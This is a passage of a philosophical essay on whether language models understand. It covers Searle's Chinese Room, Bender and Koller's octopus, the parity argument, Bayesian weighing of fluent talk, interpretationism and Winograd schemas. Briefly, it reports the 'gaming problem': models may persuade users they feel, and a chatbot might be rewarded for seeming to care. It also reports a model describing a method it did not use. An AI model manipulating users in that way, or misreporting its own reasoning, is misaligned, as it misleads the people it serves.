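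Schank and Abelson admitted in *Plans* that nobody could write a script for every possible story. A script for being stopped by the police for speeding would work well, but people who have never been stopped also cope, so they must have more general ways of planning. SAM was therefore limited in roughly the way a multiplication table is, although its scripts let it answer questions that nobody had written down in advance.

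### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked strong AI, the view that a machine running a program like Schank's literally understands stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not attribute this view to Schank himself. Nor did he object to weak AI, his term for using computers to test theories about the mind.

His argument runs as follows.

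1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols from one batch with symbols from another by their shapes.
2. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and what Searle passes back to them "answers". He knows none of this.
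3. The rules are so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
4. He still doesn't understand a word of the story. For all he knows, it could be about hamburgers or the Crimean War.
5. He has everything that a computer running the program has. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

He also answers questions about stories in English. From outside, his English and Chinese answers look equally good, but he understands only the English. Searle says that he partly understands German but understands no Chinese at all, and that the computer doesn't understand any either.

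The fifth step is supposed to cover all programs, because a person could follow any program's instructions without knowing what the symbols mean. In Searle's terms, a program has syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it will print "4", but it doesn't know that "4" means four.

### The systems reply

According to Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published the paper, the overwhelming majority of people still thought the argument was wrong two decades later, but they have never agreed on what is wrong with it.

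The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stacks of symbols. He may not understand Chinese, but the system does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be inside him, and since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, no part of him could.

This last step does not follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A kitchen can be warm, for example, even though the freezer in it is cold. McCarthy made much the same point in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), using names from Robert Louis Stevenson's story. If Mr Hyde carries out in his head a process called Dr Jekyll, and the process holds a conversation in Chinese, Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. But Jekyll may understand it, if the process meets certain other conditions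 for understanding.

Searle's better answer is to ask why anyone should think there is a second mind inside him. The only reason seems to be that the Chinese answers are good, but whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that the part of him that reads English knows that hamburgers are food, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which.

So Searle hasn't proved that the system lacks understanding, and his critics haven't given him a reason to think that it has any. That leaves the feeling that a man with a rule book, or the two together, could not possibly understand a story. Block discusses how unreliable this kind of feeling is. In an earlier paper he had imagined a robot run by an army of little people, each doing one small job, and thought it obvious that the robot had no mind. The philosopher William Lycan replied that an observer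 the size of a molecule, standing in somebody's brain, would see molecules bouncing about and find it just as obvious that they could not add up to an experience. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on imagining the scene from inside. It is also hard to have reliable feelings about a man following the rules for a whole language, because he would need an unimaginable amount of time for each answer.

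### Robots, brains and other people

Colleagues at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to real things such as hamburgers. Searle thinks this concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He also thinks it doesn't help. If he took the computer's place in the robot's head, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed out would move the legs, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before.

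This answer is less convincing than the first. The man in the robot does not know what the symbols stand for, but the reply was about the robot. A symbol that reliably appears when a hamburger is in front of the camera, and makes the arm reach for it, is connected to hamburgers whether or not the man knows it. Searle needs to show that such a connection is not enough for meaning, but he mostly repeats that the man does not understand the symbols.

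Others proposed a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the program with a man who opens and closes the valves in a set of water pipes, one for each connection between the cells. Neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he says, because the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts. He sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand anything, just as a simulation of a rainstorm does not leave anyone wet.

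A simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet, but when a computer simulates a clerk adding up a bill, it prints a real total that the customer can pay. Understanding might be more like adding than like raining, so the comparison between simulated thought and simulated rain is doubtful. Searle would say that the computer adds only in the sense that we interpret its marks as numbers.

Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide range of situations, and we knew nothing else about it, it would be rational and even irresistible to believe that it had a mind. But he thinks we should drop this belief if we found that a program explained its behaviour. He therefore accepts the evidence claim and denies the other two.

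Some critics replied that we have only behaviour to go on with other people as well. Searle answers that his question is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that understanding can't be just the running of a program, because a program can run without understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts our bodies and brains as machines, and he says that Martians with different chemistry might think too. He requires only that a thinking thing have the same causal powers as a brain, but he doesn't say what these powers are or how we could detect them. In a commentary printed with the paper, the philosopher Richard Rorty complained that however good a model of the brain somebody built, Searle could say that the brain's special powers were still hidden. Rorty also thought that if Searle trained for so many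 years that he could answer every possible question in Chinese, he would understand Chinese.

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, distinguishes the claim that thinking is not the same as computing from the claim that computers do not and cannot think. He holds that Searle's argument supports at most the first claim, and that even there it is unsound. The distinction is useful whether or not he is right about the argument, since something other than its program might make a computer think.

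### Schank's answer

Schank also wrote a commentary for the same issue, and he agreed with much of what Searle said. He wrote that none of his programs truly understood anything yet, and so none of them explained how people understand. He placed himself in the weak AI camp "with a will to move to the strong side". But his reason, unlike Searle's, was that the programs were unfinished. His trouble in making FRUMP more reliable suggests how unfinished they were.

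Schank thought Searle was plainly wrong about explanation. Psychologists had tested the idea of scripts on people, and the results supported it. Searle could reply that these experiments confirmed a theory and not a program. Schank thought the two could not be separated, because a theory of understanding has to cover so much detail that one can only tell whether it is plausible by running it on a machine.

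Schank then compared understanding to life. Biologists can describe the processes that go on in a living body and stop in a dead one, but he thought they could not say what the essence of life was or how to restart it. Similarly, he wrote, we don't really know that anyone else understands anything, and we assume it on the rather unscientific ground that we do ourselves. He found it hard to believe that philosophers had spent centuries looking for an answer in terms of chemistry.

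The comparison probably supports Schank's position more than he realised. Biologists no longer look for an essence of life beyond its processes, and we may come to treat understanding the same way. But that would be a reason to study the processes, and it doesn't support the view he and Owens expressed seven years later, that we can only ask questions and watch.

### Which objection could evidence from inside answer?

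People often treat Searle's and Block's arguments as one. *Representation in large language models*, for instance, describes the man in Searle's room as using a look-up table. But Searle allows the room any program, and he says it is "not the point at all" that machines can produce the same answers by different principles, which is the point of Block's argument.

Block thinks that some rooms of Searle's kind would be intelligent. For him, intelligence depends on whether a system's states cause one another the way our mental states do. A program that looks up whole conversations fails this test, but one whose beliefs about restaurants combine with other beliefs to produce new ones might pass. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many courses on the philosophy of AI start from Block's position.

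Research on the insides of networks can therefore answer Block's objection for individual abilities. A model that adds by a general method or keeps a record of a game is not looking up the answer, and the previous section gives examples of both. The same model may still produce other answers from something close to a lookup table.

No such research could satisfy Searle. If he sat in the room with Othello-GPT's weights on paper, he could multiply the numbers by hand and pass out legal moves without ever having heard of Othello. A researcher could find a record of the board in his sheets, change it, and see his next move change to match. Block could count this in the system's favour. Searle would say that the numbers stand for discs only because the researcher interprets them that way, and he would say the same about any other pattern she found.

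If no discovery about a program could ever count as evidence of understanding, Searle's argument rests on a view about meaning. Experiments cannot test that view, but one can still argue about it. In the previous section, Schank's code PTRANS stood for movement because of how the program used it, regardless of what anyone called it. If that is right, meaning does not always depend on an interpreter. Searle would then have to explain what else a symbol needs in order to mean something, and why the brain's signals have it.

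### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a newer argument about systems that learn only from text. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to get across, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system that has only ever seen the words cannot learn this relation.

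Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It does well at small talk. When the other islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea, because it has seen replies like that before. Then a bear attacks her. She has only some sticks, and she asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it has nothing useful to tell her.

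Block calls his machine stupid, but Bender and Koller do not say this of their octopus. They also expect the octopus to fail, whereas Block and Searle stipulate that their systems never do. The octopus is therefore no objection to judging by behaviour, because its failure to help with the bear shows that it doesn't understand. Bender and Koller predict that learning from text will not be enough when someone needs help with a new situation.

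GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave useless replies when Bender and Koller tested it on the bear example. Current models usually give sensible advice in such cases. This counts against the prediction, but less than it may seem, because the models' training text contains a lot about bears, while the islanders' messages presumably never mentioned them. A fair test would use a problem that nobody has written about.

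One reply is that text contains more about the world than the story suggests, because people write about what they see and do. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves and still developed a record of the board. But a board has a very simple structure, which the moves specify almost completely. It is less clear that text specifies how a stick feels in the hand.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas. People can't point at justice or a prime number, and they understand these terms by knowing how they connect with others. If so, the octopus might understand "prime" well but "coconut" poorly, which seems plausible.

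Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider whether a model can refer to things it has never encountered. A man who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when he says "elm", because he got the word from people who can. A model may likewise refer to elms because it got the word from a long line of speakers. But neither the man nor the model needs to understand much about elms to refer to them.

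Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from words alone, but many models now also learn from pictures. A questioner could test whether the pictures help, for example by showing a model a photograph of an unfamiliar knot and asking which end to pull to undo it. Searle would regard the pictures as just more symbols, as he did the input from the robot's camera, and a correct answer about the knot would not change his mind.

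## If behaviour is enough for people, is it enough for machines?

Some of Searle's critics replied that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too. If we credit a neighbour with understanding because of what she says and does, it seems unfair to refuse it to a machine that says and does the same things. This parity argument does not depend on the identity claim, since someone can accept the argument and still think that understanding is more than behaviour. It requires only that the evidence that satisfies us about people should also satisfy us about machines.

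### Turing's oral examination

Turing gave the argument in 1950 in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a lecture the year before, Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by chance. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same is true of a person. He wrote that instead of arguing about this endlessly, people usually have "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

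He then imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet, as teachers do to find out whether a pupil has understood something or only learned it by heart. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy trick.

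The examination is a demanding test because each question depends on the last answer. The polite convention is less satisfactory because it suggests that we credit other people with thoughts out of good manners, when most of us would say we know they think.

The problem of other minds is how we know that other people have minds. John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in 1865. I know that injuries to my body cause me pain, and that pain makes me cry out. Other people have bodies like mine and cry out as I do, so I conclude that they feel pain too. Critics object that this generalises from a single case, like finding a book in one parcel and concluding that every parcel in the van contains a book. Many philosophers prefer an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. The hypothesis that other people have minds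 explains what they say and do better than any other we can think of.

Neither answer applies neatly to machines. Mill relies on similar bodies as well as similar behaviour, and a computer shares only the behaviour with us. The other answer depends on which rival explanations are available, and a machine's behaviour may have explanations that nobody would consider for a neighbour's.

### The argument in *Nature*

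In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego revived the parity argument in a comment for *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. They count a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Their main premise, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we infer that other people understand from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, and do not "peer inside their heads" to check. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and they think it should do so in the same way for machines.

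Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the article, describes three tiers of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, problem-solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

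Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had already reached the first two. They did not require the third, since we don't consider people unintelligent for failing to revolutionise physics. They added that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models had provided. Their argument is therefore stronger than one based on small talk, because even ELIZA could sometimes manage that.

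They are less careful about what counts as a cognitive task. When critics object that models have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that asking for more shows a bias towards human beings. Daniel Story, in a comment at Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because their own definition refers to what human beings can do. They could answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, but they would need to defend either answer.

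### What else we know about people

The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the main premise in another comment at Daily Nous. He agrees that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but says such an inference must use everything we know, including how the behaviour arose. When a neighbour says something sensible, we know a human brain produced it, and we may also know that she had no phone to consult.

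Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. In a grocery, a shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that many people have been making imitation fruit, and that the shop may stock it, a glance is no longer enough, even though the apples look the same as before and she isn't prejudiced against them.

Maudlin's argument relies on other people producing intelligence in much the same way as we do. He admits that nobody knows how brains produce it, but we can often tell that two things work alike without knowing how they work. Someone who has never opened a watch can expect two watches of the same model to have the same mechanism. So Maudlin is right that we have evidence about a neighbour beyond her behaviour, and the parity argument fails in its simplest form.

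A machine could work quite differently from a person and still understand something, just as a quartz watch keeps time although it works quite differently from a clockwork one. Maudlin seems to go too far when he says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers and still be smaller than the universe, unlike a look-up table machine. The models would prove this only if we already knew they were unintelligent.

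He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro asks us to imagine instead that a present-day language model arrived in an alien probe. Its behaviour and internal workings would be the same, but we would know nothing about its history. Gilestro expects that many readers would think it more likely to be intelligent than the model we have. He accepts that a system's history is real evidence, but asks how much it should count once we have examined the system itself.

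### Is only the human mind a black box?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a stronger claim than Maudlin. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. We don't fully know how the brain works, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do. But engineers built language models to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. To establish that a machine was intelligent, he would want evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

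Suppose a user asks two models for the capital of Australia, and one outputs Canberra and the other Sydney. Engineers trained both models to predict text, so that objective cannot explain why their answers differ. An explanation would have to include something specific to each model, such as what it retained about the two cities from its training text.

The small network that learned addition is an even clearer case, because it went from memorising sums to using a general method while its training objective stayed the same. Someone who knew only the objective could not have said whether the network was recalling sums or working them out, which we would want to know before crediting it with any grasp of addition. Similarly, natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors have descendants, but this doesn't explain why a schoolgirl says that seven eights are 56. As Gilestro puts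 it, a training objective is not the same as what the trained system does.

Vannacci could reply that by the mechanism he means the whole computation, with every weight and every multiplication, which would account for each answer completely. But a complete description of the schoolgirl's nerve cells would account for her answers too, and we would not conclude from it that she had never understood multiplication. Her answers can be explained both by her nerve cells and by her understanding, just as a calculator shows 12 both because current flowed through certain transistors and because it added 5 and 7.

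Vannacci's condition also seems impossible to meet. Everything a machine does comes from its mechanism, so the mechanism can account for all of its behaviour. People appear to meet the condition only because we know so little about their brains.

He concedes that the complexity of models makes it hard to retrace how they reach an answer. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, goes further in Johnson's account, saying "we do not understand why we were successful". Bergen was not replying to Vannacci, and Chen and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

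Knowing how a machine works can still give us good reason to stop concluding that it understands, if the knowledge is specific enough. The chemist in the first section withdrew her conclusion because she found the typed replies. Learning only that the programmer wanted the program to satisfy visitors would have given her no reason to withdraw it.

Feser denies that the two sides are offering rival explanations of the same evidence. When the stage magicians Penn and Teller make a coin vanish, nobody considers whether they have magical powers, because we know they use sleight of hand, and improving the trick would not make it magic. He thinks the same is true of computers, because they respond to the shapes of symbols and not to their meanings, so a better program would only be a more convincing trick.

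This comparison helps only if we already know that the computer's methods can't produce understanding, which is what Searle was trying to prove. Nerve cells also respond to the physical properties of the signals they receive, not to what the signals mean, yet people understand things. Feser can answer this objection because he believes the human intellect is not material. Those who don't share this belief need some other reason to think brains can do what computers can't.

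### Learning from people how to seem like them

The makers of artificial fruit in Maudlin's comparison want it to look real. Training on human text can also make a machine look like the real thing, even if nobody means to deceive. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described this in a 2023 essay about sentience, the capacity to feel, and it is now called the gaming problem.

According to an extract in YFile (2023), scientists have no single test for whether an animal can feel, so they look for many different markers, which are signs of feeling in its behaviour or body. For example, if lame hens prefer food that contains a painkiller, that is some evidence that being lame hurts them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that nobody studying a mouse has to worry that it knows what people find persuasive. We do have to worry about this with a language model,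 because its training text may contain everything it needs to persuade us that it can feel.

Another extract from the essay, in LSE (2023), adds that persuading users that a system is sentient, even if it is not, could serve many objectives well. For example, a company might reward a chatbot for keeping its customers talking, and customers might talk longer to something that seemed to care about them. But the problem can arise without any such objective, because a model that predicts human text well will write "I see what you mean" where a person would have written it.

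The Ethics Blog (2025) concludes that behavioural markers are unreliable and cannot count as evidence of subjective experience in artificial systems. This is too strong, because an unreliable marker is still evidence if it appears even slightly more often in systems that have subjective experience than in those that don't. But we should give the same words less weight when they come from a system that learned them from us.

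The problem applies to understanding too, but it affects some kinds of behaviour more than others. Training text is full of remarks that people make when they understand something, and a model can easily repeat them. Success is harder to imitate, because a correct imitation of a proof is itself a proof. If the theorem is new, the model cannot have copied the proof, although it may have combined familiar methods. A model's solution to a new problem in number theory is therefore much stronger evidence that it understands the subject than a statement to that effect in its output.

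Text also leaves things out. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* that judges often decide cases partly for reasons they do not write down, such as their views on economic policy. Models learn only from the written opinions, and he says law professors find that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. We would expect the same result from either an imitator or an intelligent reader with access only to the words, and the law students are presumably intelligent. Leiter's example shows that models are ignorant of something important about courts, but it doesn't show that they understand nothing.

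### How much should fluent talk change our minds?

Bayes' rule makes it possible to work out how much imitation matters. Let U mean that a system understands what it is talking about, and T that it talks fluently. Then

P(U | T) = P(T | U) × P(U) / [P(T | U) × P(U) + P(T | not U) × P(not U)].

Before the system says anything, P(U) is the probability we give to its understanding. P(U | T) is the probability we should give afterwards. Suppose that 10% of a thousand systems understand, and that each of those has a 90% chance of talking fluently. P(U | T) then depends on how often the other 900 talk fluently.

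| | Fluent talk is rare without understanding | Fluent talk is common without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fluent talk without understanding | 1% | 60% |
| Systems that understand and talk fluently | 90 | 90 |
| Systems that talk fluently without understanding | 9 | 540 |
| Share of fluent systems that understand | 91% | 14% |

In the first case, fluent talk raises our confidence from 10% to about 91%. In the second, it rises only to about 14%, even though the conversation may be the same word for word. If systems without understanding talked fluently 90% of the time, the conversation would be no evidence of understanding, and our confidence would stay at 10%.

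The same formula can be applied to a neighbour. Almost all adults understand ordinary conversation, so we might start out 99% confident that she does. Even if people without understanding had a 60% chance of talking fluently, which is absurdly high, hearing her talk fluently would raise our confidence only slightly. We should therefore be nearly certain about her and doubtful about the machine after the same conversation. This is not a double standard, because we were nearly certain about her before she spoke. Chen and colleagues are therefore only partly right that we infer other people's understanding from behaviour.

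Maudlin's point about human brains mostly concerns P(U), the prior probability. Andrews and Birch's point concerns P(T | not U), the chance of getting the same behaviour without the capacity behind it. Gilestro also proposes a Bayesian version of Turing's game, but he describes a system's training as part of the evidence that sets P(U), which leaves out its effect on P(T | not U). Because of that effect, training on human text might make a conversation much less informative even if P(U) stayed the same.

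A machine could overcome this difficulty by providing further evidence. Suppose we are 14% confident that a fluent system understands, and it then solves an unfamiliar problem. If half of the fluent systems that understand could do this, and only 1% of those that don't, our confidence should rise to about 89%. This assumes that both figures apply to systems we have already found to be fluent, since evidence that only shows fluency again adds nothing.

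All of these numbers are invented, and the 60% would be especially hard to measure. We would have to collect systems that we knew did not understand and count how many talked fluently, but critics and defenders of language models disagree about which systems understand.

### When doubt cannot lose

Nobody can measure this chance directly, so whenever a machine does something new, a sceptic can say that a system without understanding would probably have done the same. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap, and he thinks people fell into it long before there were computers.

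Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. According to Gilestro, printers in 1772 would not believe that an African woman had written the poems, and eighteen prominent men examined her on the classics before signing a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. He didn't identify a fault that better poems could have corrected, and Gilestro thinks no poem would have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning and is not comparing the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything that happens to machines.

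He asks sceptics about AI to say what would change their minds. They must answer before seeing the results, and describe a test that somebody could run and that applies equally to people and animals. He thinks some sceptics can do this. Someone who doubts that a model's words connect with the world, for example, can say what kind of connection she is looking for and how it would show up.

This demand is fair to anyone who presents scepticism as a conclusion from evidence, but less clearly fair to Searle or Feser, who say they are making a conceptual point. A mathematician can't say what drawing would persuade her that someone had squared the circle with ruler and compasses either, and that is no fault, because she has a proof that it can't be done. Searle and Feser can reasonably ignore new results about what machines can do if their arguments are as good as hers, but not if those arguments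 are as doubtful as they seemed in the previous section.

Gilestro also complains that sceptics often appeal to "real" understanding as something extra that would make no observable difference, inside the machine or out. He sees no reason to believe in something that no evidence could count for or against.

### Interpretationism

Some philosophers go further and deny that there could be a hidden fact about understanding. Interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them. On this view, a system is a believer if someone who knew enough about it could make good sense of what it does by treating it as one.

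When we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something, we ask what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. People who play chess against a computer can't follow its circuits, but they expect it to see a threat to its queen and move the queen. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, over a wide enough range, really has beliefs.

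This may seem to make belief too easy to attribute. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we could predict this just as well by knowing that it is a lectern. With people, the intentional stance reveals patterns in behaviour that other methods miss. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could predict each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order, but without the idea of buying shares they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

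Davidson starts from an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker says a certain word whenever it starts to rain, the interpreter will suppose that she has noticed the rain and that the word means rain. The interpreter can't work out what she means without assuming something about what she believes, so he has to assume that she is mostly right about obvious things and mostly consistent. Davidson held that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about her meanings and beliefs is all there is to know about them.

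This view gives the parity argument its best defence. It holds that a neighbour understands because we can make sense of her as someone who does, and we don't have to guess at something hidden behind her remarks. If a language model explains a joke, finds the mistake in a proof and simplifies its explanation for a beginner, we can make sense of it in the same way. If everything it would do in every situation fits the claim that it understands, asking whether it really does would be like asking whether notes that every shop accepts are really money. Vannacci's appeal to mechanism would not matter either, since Dennett's stockbroker still has beliefs even though the Martians know his whole mechanism.

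Interpretationism also avoids the circularity of analytical behaviourism, because an interpreter attributes the man's belief about the dental appointment together with his wish to be on time, and judges the two by how well they explain what he does.

Look-up table machines are still a problem, because we could interpret one perfectly well until its table ran out, and Dennett's ban on exponential searches would rule it out only by referring to its inner workings. Davidson's views also support the case for machines less than they first seem to. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he argued that typed answers are not enough, because an interpreter has to see how a speaker's words relate to things in the world. He had earlier imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical copy of him. He said the copy would behave just as he did but its words would mean nothing, because it had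 never learned them from anything. So Davidson, like Maudlin, cared about where behaviour came from.

It can also be unclear whether we should interpret the model or the character it is playing. A model told to play a shy nineteen-year-old will talk like one, and we could predict its replies quite well by supposing that it believes it is nineteen, but only until someone changed the instructions. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan similarly asks whether it makes sense to speak of consciousness when a system's behaviour may be "merely" role play. We can interpret the characters in a novel too, but only the novelist has beliefs. An interpretationist could reply that we should credit the model only with beliefs that persist when it changes roles. For example, it may well use the same facts about Canberra whichever character it is playing.

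Sometimes no interpretation fits everything a system does. The model that Gurnee's team altered said a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in Spanish. An interpretationist can say there is no fact about which language it believed the passage was in. People can be like this too, as when a man insists that a ladder is safe but won't climb it. If such cases are common in language models, we should not expect a plain yes or no to whether they understand.

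Recent writers disagree about what this implies for the models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers interpretationism alongside a rival view that requires the right internal representations. It finds some signs of belief and desire in how models play strategic games, but calls the evidence inconclusive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are bolder in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start with ordinary observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions, and argue that answering questions involves knowledge, which involves belief. Someone who thinks ChatGPT only appears to answer questions will reject the first step. Dennett himself, in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), warned against machines that pass for human and wanted the law to forbid them.

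Even if interpretationism is true, imitation weakens the evidence from a short conversation. The view ties belief to what a system would do across a wide range of situations, and an hour of fluent talk is a small and possibly misleading sample. A system might say all the right things about ladders because people have written so much about them, then recommend a dangerous one when the user describes an unfamiliar design. To find out whether the system understood ladders, an interpretationist would have to ask about the unfamiliar design too.

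## Which behaviour separates understanding from imitation?

Most people cannot look inside a model, so what they learn about its understanding depends largely on which questions they ask. For example, they can ask about an unfamiliar ladder, a question that nobody has already answered in writing. Schank worked on the problem of which questions to ask in the 1980s, starting from the idea that understanding comes in degrees.

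### Explaining what one did

In *The Cognitive Computer* (1984), written with Peter Childers, Schank distinguished three degrees of understanding: making sense, cognitive understanding and empathy. A program that makes sense of a restaurant story can report what happened in it. A program with cognitive understanding can also connect the story with what it has learned from earlier experience. Empathy means sharing the feelings of the people involved. According to Kirkus Reviews, Schank saw his group's work as moving from making sense towards cognitive understanding, but thought no machine would ever reach truly human empathy.

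He then proposed testing a system by having it explain what it did and why. This requires more than the imitation game, in which a machine only has to seem human. A story in Schank and Owens's paper shows how much answering a "why" question can take. An undercover agent follows a suspect into a hardware store and is standing next to a display of ropes when the suspect starts looking at him nervously. The agent therefore measures off some rope, pays for it and leaves. The question is why he bought it.

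The agent bought the rope because buying something is inconspicuous in a shop, and the rope was nearest. A system that only knew about shops would answer that he needed rope. Schank and Owens admitted that they didn't know how to make a program find the right answer without searching through everything it knew. A current language model would very probably find it, but the story has been in print since 1987, so the model may have seen it in training. A careful questioner would therefore change the details, for example by having the agent buy a gnome in a garden centre.

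Schank and Owens were especially interested in how people explain surprising events. They asked people to explain the death of Swale, a champion racehorse found dead in his stall. Some were reminded of Jim Fixx, who wrote books about jogging and died of a heart attack, and suggested that racing had brought out a hidden heart defect in the horse. A horse and an author have little in common on the surface, so the comparison suggests people were thinking about causes. By contrast, a program called IPP looked for regularities in news stories without explaining them, and it could treat a coincidence in a few reports of bombings as a general rule.

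*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of a subject and helps to predict and compress information about it. A short explanation from principles leaves out incidental details and so gives other people a compressed model. The paper suggests that we came to value such explanations because they helped us find people who had a skill and could pass it on.

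Schank's test works well for people who have to produce explanations themselves, but a language model has read millions of explanations and may only be repeating one. The test also combines two demands, explaining the subject and explaining how one reached the answer, and a system can meet the first without the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly explained how to add 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had added them a different way. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right would also fail to explain what they did, but we wouldn't conclude from this that they didn't understand stockings.

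### One answer, three methods

A right answer is weak evidence of understanding if several methods lead to it. Schank and Slade (1985), in *Education and Computers*, imagine three boys who all answer 5 when their teacher asks for the longest side of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4. One boy remembers the 3-4-5 triangle. Another squares the two sides, adds the squares and takes the square root. The third was daydreaming when the class learned this, so he draws the triangle carefully, sees that the longest side is a little over 4, and guesses that the answer is a whole number.

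Schank and Slade thought that the boy with the formula had not needed to think at all. This seems harsh, since he may know why the formula works, and we can't tell from his answer of 5 whether he does. The teacher could learn more by asking other questions. The table adds two invented questions. The boys who rely on memory or the formula are assumed to ignore the angle.

| Shorter sides and the angle between them | Remembers 3-4-5 | Uses the formula | Draws the triangle |
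|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4, right angle | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 7, right angle | no answer | 8.6 | about 8.5 |
| 3 and 4, angle of 60° | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | about 3.5 |

A question is useful when the methods we want to tell apart would answer it differently. Experimenters often forget this. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) objects that many claims of new mental abilities in models depend on success at a problem that supposedly requires the ability. Such success shows the ability only if no simpler method could have solved the problem.

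### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted questions that a machine could not answer from surface patterns. In 2012 he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge, named after an example by Terry Winograd. In a typical schema, the machine reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and must say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small".

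The two versions have nearly the same words, so a program that associates fitting problems with suitcases will give the same answer to both and get one right. It will score 50%, no better than guessing. If it earns a point only when it gets both versions right, it will score zero. A guesser would get both right a quarter of the time, and ten schemas in a row about once in a million attempts.

The challenge seemed to work at first, when the best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right. For *WinoGrande* (2019), Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 similar problems from online workers and used an algorithm to remove those that could be solved by word associations. People scored 94% on the new problems, and the best models scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how much training they received. A model trained on the new problems then scored 90.1% on the original schemas.

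Quanta Magazine (2021) still described Winograd schemas as one way, perhaps the best way, to assess machine understanding. Soon afterwards, Levesque's co-authors Davis and Morgenstern helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Neither set of problems is a serious test for current models.

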